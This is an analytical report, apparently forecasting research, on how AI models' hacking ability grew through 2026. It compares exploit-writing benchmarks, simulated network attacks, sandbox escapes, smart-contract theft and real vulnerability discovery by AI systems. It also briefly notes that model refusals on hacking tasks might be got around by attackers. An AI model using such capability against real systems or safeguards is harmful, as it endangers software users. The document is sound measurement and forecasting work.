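GPT-6 Astra was only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index, yet only GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy. An all-or-nothing test exaggerates the difference, but nobody could have predicted it from the general scores. GPT-6 Astra was also the first OpenAI model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, although it was behind Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering.

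GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. Epoch AI saw a very large leap in its hacking skill, while METR judged that its software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. But those models included Mythos 5, which had come out the same month, so Sol's programming skill could also have been well above the trend of a few months earlier. The two findings therefore don't establish that Sol improved at hacking alone.

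Two strong general models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%, according to scores Epoch AI collected. The zeros show that a capable general model can lack hacking skill, but not how close either model was to a first success.

AISI expects to test other companies' models. Testing a Claude model of GPT-6 Astra's generation on Zero Energy would allow a more direct comparison, because Anthropic had the higher coding score. If the Claude model failed where GPT-6 Astra succeeded, that would be a reason to doubt that coding scores predict which model will pass a hacking test first.

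## Tests of exploit writing and simulated network attacks

Developers and outside researchers also test attack skill directly, by asking a model to turn a known flaw into a working exploit or to attack a simulated company network from start to finish. Between February and April 2026, the best results on some of these tests went from almost no successes to regular success. The network tests gave some warning of this jump, because Claude Opus 4.6 could already get halfway through an attack that no model had finished. The exploit tests gave much less warning, and the hardest public ones were released only after Claude Mythos Preview.

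### From two exploits to 181

The largest jump was on Anthropic's Firefox test. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, and the next version of Firefox fixed them. Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for the old version in two of several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues then turned the exercise into a benchmark of 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

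The success rate rose from about 1% or less to 72% in two months. The test's design may explain part of that jump. All the flaws were in the same part of one browser version, so they probably shared many obstacles. A model that learned to get past them could go quickly from failing nearly every time to succeeding most of the time. Scores on a mixed set of targets should rise more gradually.

Anthropic's test on open-source software is more varied, covering about a thousand projects. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these projects. The model has to find the flaws itself, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it can cause on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control of the program (tier 5).

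Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers, one in tier 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two tiers, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5. If either older model had matched Mythos Preview's tier 5 rate of ten in 7,000, its chance of ending with none would have been about 1 in 22,000, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Still, Mythos Preview reached tier 5 at only 0.14% of entry points, and nobody knows how many of the rest contain an exploitable flaw.

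### GPT-5.4 as a halfway point

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a broader test of exploit writing. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to build an exploit that runs code without permission. The exploit must use that flaw to count as a success.

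The researchers first ran every task with the usual protections switched off. They then switched the protections on and reran the tasks that each model had solved:

| Model | Solved, protections off | Solved again, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
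| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved ten times as many ExploitGym tasks as Opus 4.6, but the change looks less sudden when GPT-5.4 is included. GPT-5.4 solved 3.6 times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview solved 2.9 times as many as GPT-5.4. AISI had already run GPT-5.4 ten times on a simulated network when it published its first Mythos Preview results, so testers had access to that model by then. If ExploitGym had existed a little earlier, a forecaster who tested every company's models could have seen exploit writing improve before Anthropic's announcement.

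Among the Claude models on general sale, the count fell from 15 with Opus 4.6 to 7 with Opus 4.7, so following only those models would have suggested that skill was declining. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after classifying a flaw as unexploitable. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's reported effort to reduce Opus 4.7's security performance may partly explain the drop.

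The two-hour limit also hid part of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues extended it to six hours for these two models, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, with no clear plateau. A short test that was nearly sufficient for Opus 4.6 would therefore have underestimated its successor.

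### Partial credit on the way to an exploit

ExploitGym counts only complete exploits. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit, with 16 milestones sorted into five tiers. It tested nine models on 41 Chrome flaws, supplying a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it. Each model had three tries per flaw, with up to 300 turns per try, and only the best try counted. The engine's protections stayed on, including its sandbox, a barrier meant to stop a flaw in the engine from giving an attacker wider control.

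The table shows how many of the 41 flaws selected models took to each stage:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Limited control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Ran their own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
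| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher count for Mythos Preview, 21 of 41, which includes runs in which the test software prompted the model. GPT-5.5 completed an exploit only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

Cheng and colleagues found that only Opus 4.6 and later models had gained any control inside the sandbox. A forecaster using this benchmark in February 2026 would have seen models reach the middle of the ladder for the first time but still produce no complete exploits.

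However, gaining limited control was a poor guide to how soon a model would get beyond the sandbox. The public models gained limited control in 54 cases, counting each pair of model and flaw as one case, and got beyond the sandbox in only two of them, or 4%. Mythos Preview gained limited control on 35 flaws and got beyond the sandbox on 21 of them, or 60%. A forecaster who knew about those 35 flaws in advance and applied the 4% rate would have expected it to get beyond the sandbox on only one or two.

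More turns would probably not have helped the public models much. Lee and Brumley found that failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left. If the models had been short of turns, many runs would have failed at the limit. Lee and Brumley think the public models lacked the reasoning needed for the later stages. If so, a forecaster could not have estimated the next model's score by giving an existing model more turns.

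Experienced exploit writers also underestimated Mythos Preview, in several cases expecting it to stop well below the tier it reached. On one flaw, it carried out an approach that Lee had privately discussed with the developer of an existing exploit, and that they had rejected as too complex to work reliably.

Partial scores also depend on the test software. Prompting GPT-5.5 during its runs raised the number of flaws on which it gained limited control from 13 to 22, but similar prompts lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from 16 to 8. The Gemini runs also had about three times as many technical failures. The same rise between two models would look like rapid progress, so a trend in partial scores is useful only if the test software stays the same.

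Anthropic was already running its five-tier test on open-source software before Mythos Preview, so people inside the company could have seen a warning in the results. The only hint was one tier 3 crash from each older model, which was no reason to expect ten tier 5 results from the next model.

### Halfway through a network attack

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, gave a better early signal. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, so a model that fails to finish still gets a score.

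In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

A simple calculation shows what a forecaster could have inferred from those 16 steps. Suppose each of n steps succeeds with probability p and the attack ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then:

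average = p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the success rate per step, and pⁿ is again the chance of finishing the whole attack:

| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Expected completions in 10 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | About 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 97.6% | 4 or 5 | 3 |

The formula slightly overestimates both models' performance. This may be because some steps are much harder than others, but with ten attempts per model, the differences could also be chance. Even so, anyone who knew Opus 4.6's average should have expected a slightly better model to finish the attack soon, so the first completion in April was unsurprising by this measure.

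The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour would still occur by chance nearly one time in five.

The result on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is stronger evidence. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network around that system. AISI reported in May that the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

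GPT-5.5's published scores on The Last Ones also differ slightly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two completions in ten attempts, while AISI's May post reports three. This difference is too small to indicate a change in skill.

### Simulated theft from smart contracts

SCONE-bench has the fastest published trend. It tests whether a model can find a flaw in a smart contract and steal the contract's money in a simulation. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. In May, Cheng and colleagues tested models on an updated set of 12 real exploits, all reported after January 1, 2026, later than any tested model's training data.

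With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next best model. The total had doubled every 1.1 months among Anthropic's models before Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months from Opus 4.5 onwards. When Anthropic's researchers published the original benchmark in 2025, they expected the doubling to level off eventually, but Cheng and colleagues noted in May that this had not happened yet.

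The trend cannot continue for long on this set of contracts. Doubling every 0.7 months would multiply the total by about 145,000 in a year, turning $35 million into $5 trillion. Mythos Preview had already exploited every contract in the set, so later models could improve only by taking more money from each one. Their totals would level off even if their hacking skill kept growing.

The dollar total is also a poor measure of skill because it depends on how much money each contract held. Learning to exploit one contract that held a lot of money may double a model's total, while learning to exploit several that held little would hardly change it. The number of contracts each model could exploit and how often it succeeded would be more useful for forecasting.

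### What was visible in March 2026

Most of this evidence came out too late to help predict Mythos Preview. When the model was announced, Anthropic thought no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out about a month later. In March, the best direct evidence outsiders had on exploit writing was Anthropic's description of Opus 4.6 as much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

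That description was accurate but soon went out of date. Anthropic's researchers were already testing a newer model, Mythos Preview, around that time, so public information lagged behind what the company had. A forecaster should have allowed for that lag, although its length was unknown.

The two Firefox successes showed that Opus 4.6 could sometimes do the whole task. To estimate how fast the success rate was rising, a forecaster would also have needed an earlier model's rate, measured over hundreds of attempts. With only one model's rate, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that reliable exploit writing was coming, perhaps within a year, but would have had no good reason to expect it the following month.

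A similar pattern appeared on ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits and the later Opus 5 produced 99. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are easy to notice only because the later models did well. But they suggest that forecasters should pay attention to the first rare successes, even when the average score is close to zero.

### Conditions that made the tests easier

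Anthropic ran its own Firefox, open-source and smart-contract tests. It also ran its models on ExploitBench, and Lee and Brumley then verified the results. For ExploitGym, it supplied the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 results. Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions on ExploitGym, but Cheng and colleagues say all models had identical prompts. If the extra file helped, it may explain some of Mythos Preview's lead. It can't explain GPT-5.5's 120 successes or AISI's results, so the evidence for a jump doesn't come only from Anthropic.

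Missing protections matter more. Anthropic's Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so a successful exploit alone would not have taken over a real user's computer. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's count fell from 157 to 45 when the researchers switched the protections on.

Part of that fall may be chance, because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time under the same conditions. On the ExploitBench tasks where Mythos Preview managed a complete exploit, it typically did so in two of its three tries. If it were equally consistent on ExploitGym, rerunning the 157 tasks without any change would give about 105 successes. The protections would then explain the fall from about 105 to 45, which is more than half of the total fall.

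AISI's two early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. The results therefore show that a model could attack a small, weakly protected network from inside, but not whether it could have broken in.

Both new benchmarks gave the models a known flaw, so their scores mostly measure exploit development. However, some models found and used a different flaw from the one supplied. Mythos Preview did so in 69 of the 226 ExploitGym tasks where it reached the hidden flag, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of 210. Wang and colleagues excluded these successes from their main counts, which therefore understate how often the models broke in.

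Refusals may also explain some of the low scores. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the researchers had the outer safety filters removed where they could. An attacker might get around such refusals, so a forecast of what attackers could do should treat these scores as minimums.

### Results since the summer

OpenAI reported on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, less than four months after the benchmark's publication. The model was set up as it would be for approved security work. Because Astra might have seen information about the older flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

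noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, gives Astra's score on the new version as 39.0%. Memory of published solutions could explain part of the gap between 100% and 39.0%, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and some may be impossible. The same post gives Astra's ExploitGym score as 42.4%. If that covers the full set of 898 tasks, Astra solved about 381, more than twice as many as Mythos Preview.

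Anthropic's later models improved by smaller amounts. Mythos 5 produced 221 Firefox exploits, 40 more than Mythos Preview, and that total leaves little room for further gains on the test. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal security tests.

The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested Astra on harder and more realistic targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

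| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Below the Elite tier, expected difficulty poorly predicted how well the models did. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The models did reach a limit at the Elite tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

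Astra also improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. On Irregular's short evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, average success rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. This is another reason not to treat hacking as a single skill that improves at one rate.

The change between the two models also looks less abrupt on Irregular's CyScenarioBench than on AISI's Zero Energy range, which Astra completed and Sol did not. Sol already succeeded about a quarter of the time across CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios. A forecaster watching only Zero Energy would have seen no progress until a model could reliably complete the whole attack.

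## What AI systems have found in real software

Vulnerability reports to software makers, the rewards companies pay for them, and the notices published after a fix form a public record of security research. AI systems first appeared in that record in 2024, long before coding agents could write exploits reliably. The record mostly covers vulnerability discovery, and most early successes relied on specialised software and human judgement as well as a general model.

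### Big Sleep

By early October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. Google Project Zero (2024), the Google security team that built Big Sleep with Google DeepMind, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. DARPA (2024), the US military's research agency, reported that an AI system had found a less serious SQLite bug two months earlier, in the semifinal of a contest the agency ran. AI systems were therefore finding unknown flaws in real software at least 18 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

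Big Sleep used a general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with tools for reading code and running programs in a debugger. Its developers narrowed the search by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code, removing the trivial ones by hand and having the agent look for related mistakes. They thought models of the time were better suited to this than to an open-ended search.

The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The team had not found it after 150 hours of processor time, but still thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as its agent. Big Sleep was therefore good evidence in late 2024 that AI could find such flaws, but weak evidence that it was better at this than existing tools.

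In 2025 Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep had helped find a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, who were about to use it. The agent again did not work alone, since Google's threat intelligence group had contributed information to the search.

### XBOW and the HackerOne ranking

HackerOne is a website where companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for a reward called a bug bounty. In 2025 XBOW, a start-up's automated system for attacking web applications, became the first AI system to top the site's US ranking. That August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

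XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes much specialised software and human work around the model, although the company calls its system fully autonomous. HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so the company built a scoring system to pick the promising ones, and staff helped interpret each target company's rules. Programs called validators then checked every suspected flaw, some using a language model and others running a fixed test. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt credited the fixed tests for the system's success and warned against trusting a language model's report of a flaw, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW's security team reviewed each report before submitting it, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

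XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, with these results at the time of its post:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Acknowledged, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

The post also claims that companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which these figures contradict. Companies had fixed or acknowledged 433 (49%) of the 886 reports with an outcome. The duplicates may still show skill, because the system may have found a real flaw that someone else reported first. XBOW adds that many of the "informative" reports concerned kinds of flaw that a company's rules excluded.

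HackerOne ranks participants by the number and severity of the flaws they find, as TechSpot explains, so the ranking rewards volume. Suppose an automated system scans 10,000 websites and finds a flaw on 2% of them, while a skilled person tests 40 sites and finds a flaw on half. The system reports 200 flaws and the person reports 20, although the person is 25 times as likely to find a flaw on any given site. The system could widen the gap by choosing easier targets, without becoming more skilled.

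The date XBOW reached the top also depended on business decisions. The company tested its system first on contest tasks, then on 104 scenarios of its own, then on open-source web applications, and finally on HackerOne. It stopped trying to climb the ranking once it had come first worldwide. An earlier start or a larger budget would have moved the date even with the same technology. The company doesn't name the underlying model in its account, so a forecaster can't match the result to a particular model's release.

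The vulnerability reports are better evidence than the ranking. By mid-2025, an AI system was finding hundreds of valid flaws in live websites without seeing their source code, which is harder than solving a contest task on an isolated machine.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took place in August 2025 under more controlled conditions. Seven teams' systems searched open-source software for about 143 hours without human help, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). The organisers had written most of the planted flaws by hand so that models could not have learned about them in training. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 to spend on language models.

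In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

The 86% counts every flaw that at least one of seven teams found, so it resembles a pass@7 score. If the teams' successes had been independent, they would have reached the same total even if each had found an average of only 25% of the flaws. The systems also had a far more restrictive computing environment in the semifinal, so better AI explains only part of the rise from 37%.

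Much of the work in the final was conventional. Five of the seven teams combined fuzzing with language models that looked for flaws directly, while the other two relied on fuzzing to prove flaws and used models in a supporting role. The company Trail of Bits came second although it chose not to use the most advanced reasoning models. It split the work into small, well-defined tasks that cheaper models could handle. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000, or 23%, went on language models.

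DARPA's widely quoted average of $152 is the cost per successful task, which could be a repair or an assessment of someone else's report. Dividing the total cost by the 72 flaws found gives about $5,000 per flaw, although that total also includes the cost of repairs.

After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists further prizes for securing important software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. So specialised AI systems were already finding flaws in major software before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which placed third in the contest and sells a rival product, called the new model "very cool" but said AI systems had been doing this kind of work in his field for a while.

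### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

In early 2026, general models began finding flaws in real software with little specialized setup. Carlini and colleagues gave Anthropic's ordinary coding agent an isolated copy of the software and a short, general request to look for flaws. They still used an existing tool to confirm memory errors, another copy of the model to screen the findings, and hired experts to check the most severe ones before anyone contacted the software's makers.

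All 112 of Opus 4.6's reports on Firefox proved to be real bugs, so the true rate of false reports is unlikely to be above about 3%. Comparing this with XBOW's far lower success rate is unfair because the Firefox bugs were memory errors. A program can detect these almost perfectly, so false reports never reached Mozilla, the browser's maker. The result provides little evidence about the model's accuracy on flaws that are harder to confirm, or about how many bugs it missed.

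By April 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands more candidate flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Expert contractors reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic calculated that it had found more than a thousand critical flaws if the model's other ratings were similarly accurate.

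The sampling error on the 89% is only about four points either way. A bigger problem is that Anthropic sent its most severe findings for human review first, so the 198 may not represent the thousands not yet checked. Fewer than 1% of the candidates had been fully fixed at that point, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest so that attackers could not use them. For some of these, it published cryptographic fingerprints that will let outsiders confirm later that it already had the findings.

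The searches were fairly cheap. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the cost of the whole search matters more for forecasting what attackers can afford. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found a vulnerability that people and fuzzers had missed since 2010, though Anthropic thought it would be hard to exploit.

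### Whether small models could have done it

The security company AISLE soon disputed that these finds required a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small, cheap open-weight models reproduced much of the analysis when AISLE gave them the flaws Anthropic had showcased. He argued that the advantage lies in the system around the model, and AISLE sells such a system.

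The LessWrong thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* quotes the main result from his post. All eight models AISLE tried, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

However, AISLE had first isolated the relevant code. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models also received hints and a description of what to look for. Recognising a flaw in a selected passage of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

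False alarms are the other difficulty. A commenter in a copy of the LessWrong thread counted 18 correct detections in 18 tests, but also 12 false positives in 18. Suppose a model with those error rates searches 1,000 passages of code, one of which contains a flaw. It flags the flaw and about 666 sound passages, so only 0.15% of its alarms are correct, and a person or another program has to check them all. Eighteen tests are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms for the one real flaw.

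AISLE responded by building the checking into its system. *System Over Model* describes a scanner that the company tested with six models on both vulnerable and repaired code, because a good scanner must not report a flaw that has been fixed. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort pointed to public credits for flaws that AISLE had found. He also cited a ranking from the University of California, Berkeley, that placed the company first in three of eight categories.

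Those credits show that AISLE's system finds unknown flaws in real software, but not that a small model inside it would be enough, because the credits list the finder and not the model. Like a HackerOne ranking, they also depend on how much the finder searched. Trail of Bits' success with cheaper models, however, supports Fort's broader point that a good system can make up for a weaker model. If he is right, a skilled team could have used AI to find vulnerabilities effectively well before the general models' own scores suggested it.

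### The case of curl

The open-source program curl transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written for years about the security reports it receives, so readers can trace how AI reports to a single project went from worthless to useful.

Curl began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019, with rewards of $500 to $10,000. According to LWN, Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 only about 5% did, and about 20% were "AI slop", meaning plausible but worthless text from a language model. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour each, so at a 5% success rate the team spent at least 30 hours of work for every real flaw.

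The first accurate AI report came from Big Sleep the next month. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, produced mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. The list led to about 50 fixes. Rogers and AISLE then sent more lists. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* that the two had submitted over 400 suspected problems by October, few of them completely false.

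The same team received both useful and useless AI reports in the same months. Their quality depended on the tools and the people using them. A forecaster who judged AI by the average report in 2025 would have thought it bad at finding flaws, even though the best users were already getting good results.

Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl security moves again*. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them were written with AI, and 15% to 16% described genuine vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards may have driven off the people who sent junk, which would explain some of the improvement in quality but not why the number of reports doubled.

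| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI slop | Not given | About 17% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, Anthropic's scanner only | 45 at once | 11% |

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May the curl team was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day. If about 15% were genuine, the team was learning of roughly one real vulnerability a week, compared with one every ten weeks in early 2025.

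Mythos Preview contributed little by comparison. Someone with access to the model scanned curl's code and sent the team a report on May 6 that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one, which was of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, classed three of the other four as false positives and one as an ordinary bug, while Epoch AI counts all four as false positives. The report also described about 20 bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing.

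Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so the easiest flaws were gone. Epoch AI took the Mythos Preview scan's result as a sign that those tools had found nearly everything the model could have found. But *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, that AISLE and others found after the scan. AISLE found six of them. The scan was a single search that missed flaws other systems could find, so it is poor evidence of the limit of what the model could find.

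In October curl fixed another 22 vulnerabilities in one release. One was high severity, the first at that level since October 2023, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

The newest figures come from a free scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. In November, the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but most overstated it. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed.

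Anthropic's contractors agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings far more often than curl's maintainers agreed with the scanner. The two groups reviewed findings in different software, and the findings may have come from different models. But maintainers also judge whether anyone would use the program in the way a report describes, and Stenberg thinks many AI findings depend on combinations of options that nobody would use. Counts of AI-found vulnerabilities can therefore differ greatly depending on who judges them.

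Curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from January to mid-November 2026. Its bounty programme took more than six years, from 2019 to July 2025, to produce the same number.

### Better models or more searching

Epoch AI looked for the same surge across the industry by counting the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations among those that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The count was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.62 times the baseline in May.

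The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI warned that higher spending might explain it. Older models could have produced the whole increase if the organisations searched about 3.6 times as much in May, but if they searched only twice as much, the same amount of searching must have found about 1.8 times as many flaws. Anthropic's free usage credits make a large rise in searching likely, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak.

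But extra searching usually brings diminishing returns, because different runs keep finding the same flaws. In that case, spending would have had to rise by more than 3.6 times to explain the May count by itself. Epoch AI had no figures for what the 21 organisations spent, so it could not separate the two causes.

Curl's experience supports the spending explanation. Stenberg dates the surge in good reports to about March 2026, before Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview. In April, maintainers of more than 25 other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Most of the people sending those reports must have used other models, which were evidently good enough once enough people tried them.

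Glasswing's members gave some evidence that the model itself was better. Amazon Web Services found it superior to earlier models, and Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but credited several leading models, including OpenAI's. All three were partners with early access, and none reported comparing two models on the same budget.

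Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Those advantages could raise the number of published flaws even if the model found no more of them, because people have to check each finding before anyone fixes it. A team that can check 100 reports a month will confirm 20 flaws if a fifth of the reports are genuine and 80 if four fifths are.

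In Anthropic's open-source test, Opus 5 had twice the discovery rate of Opus 4.8. The test comes closer than any disclosure count to separating skill from spending, but it compares two later models, so it can't show how much of the spring's increase came from Mythos Preview.

Published counts of flaws also lag behind the models' skill at finding them. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's maker and publishing the details. A flaw that a model found and Anthropic reported in early April could therefore remain unpublished until mid-August.

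## What surveys and scenarios predicted, and what happened

Before 2026, few people published forecasts of how skilled AI would be at hacking by a given date, and most of those forecasts were too low. The most accurate forecasters generally expected fast progress across AI. This evidence is thin because nearly every forecast with a clear outcome was about one benchmark, Cybench.

### The AI Digest survey

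AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) set out the questions. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Epoch AI, which later analysed the answers, describes the respondents as fairly junior and inclined to expect rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

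| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Contest hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing ordinary software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Using ordinary computer programs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | AI research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

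A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches an engineer's reference solution. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen written explanations and suggests two reasons. Some respondents wrote that the tasks looked hard instead of extrapolating the trend in scores. An S-curve fitted to the two scores then available would have given 87%, much closer to the result. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores because doing well on a hacking test would bring scrutiny.

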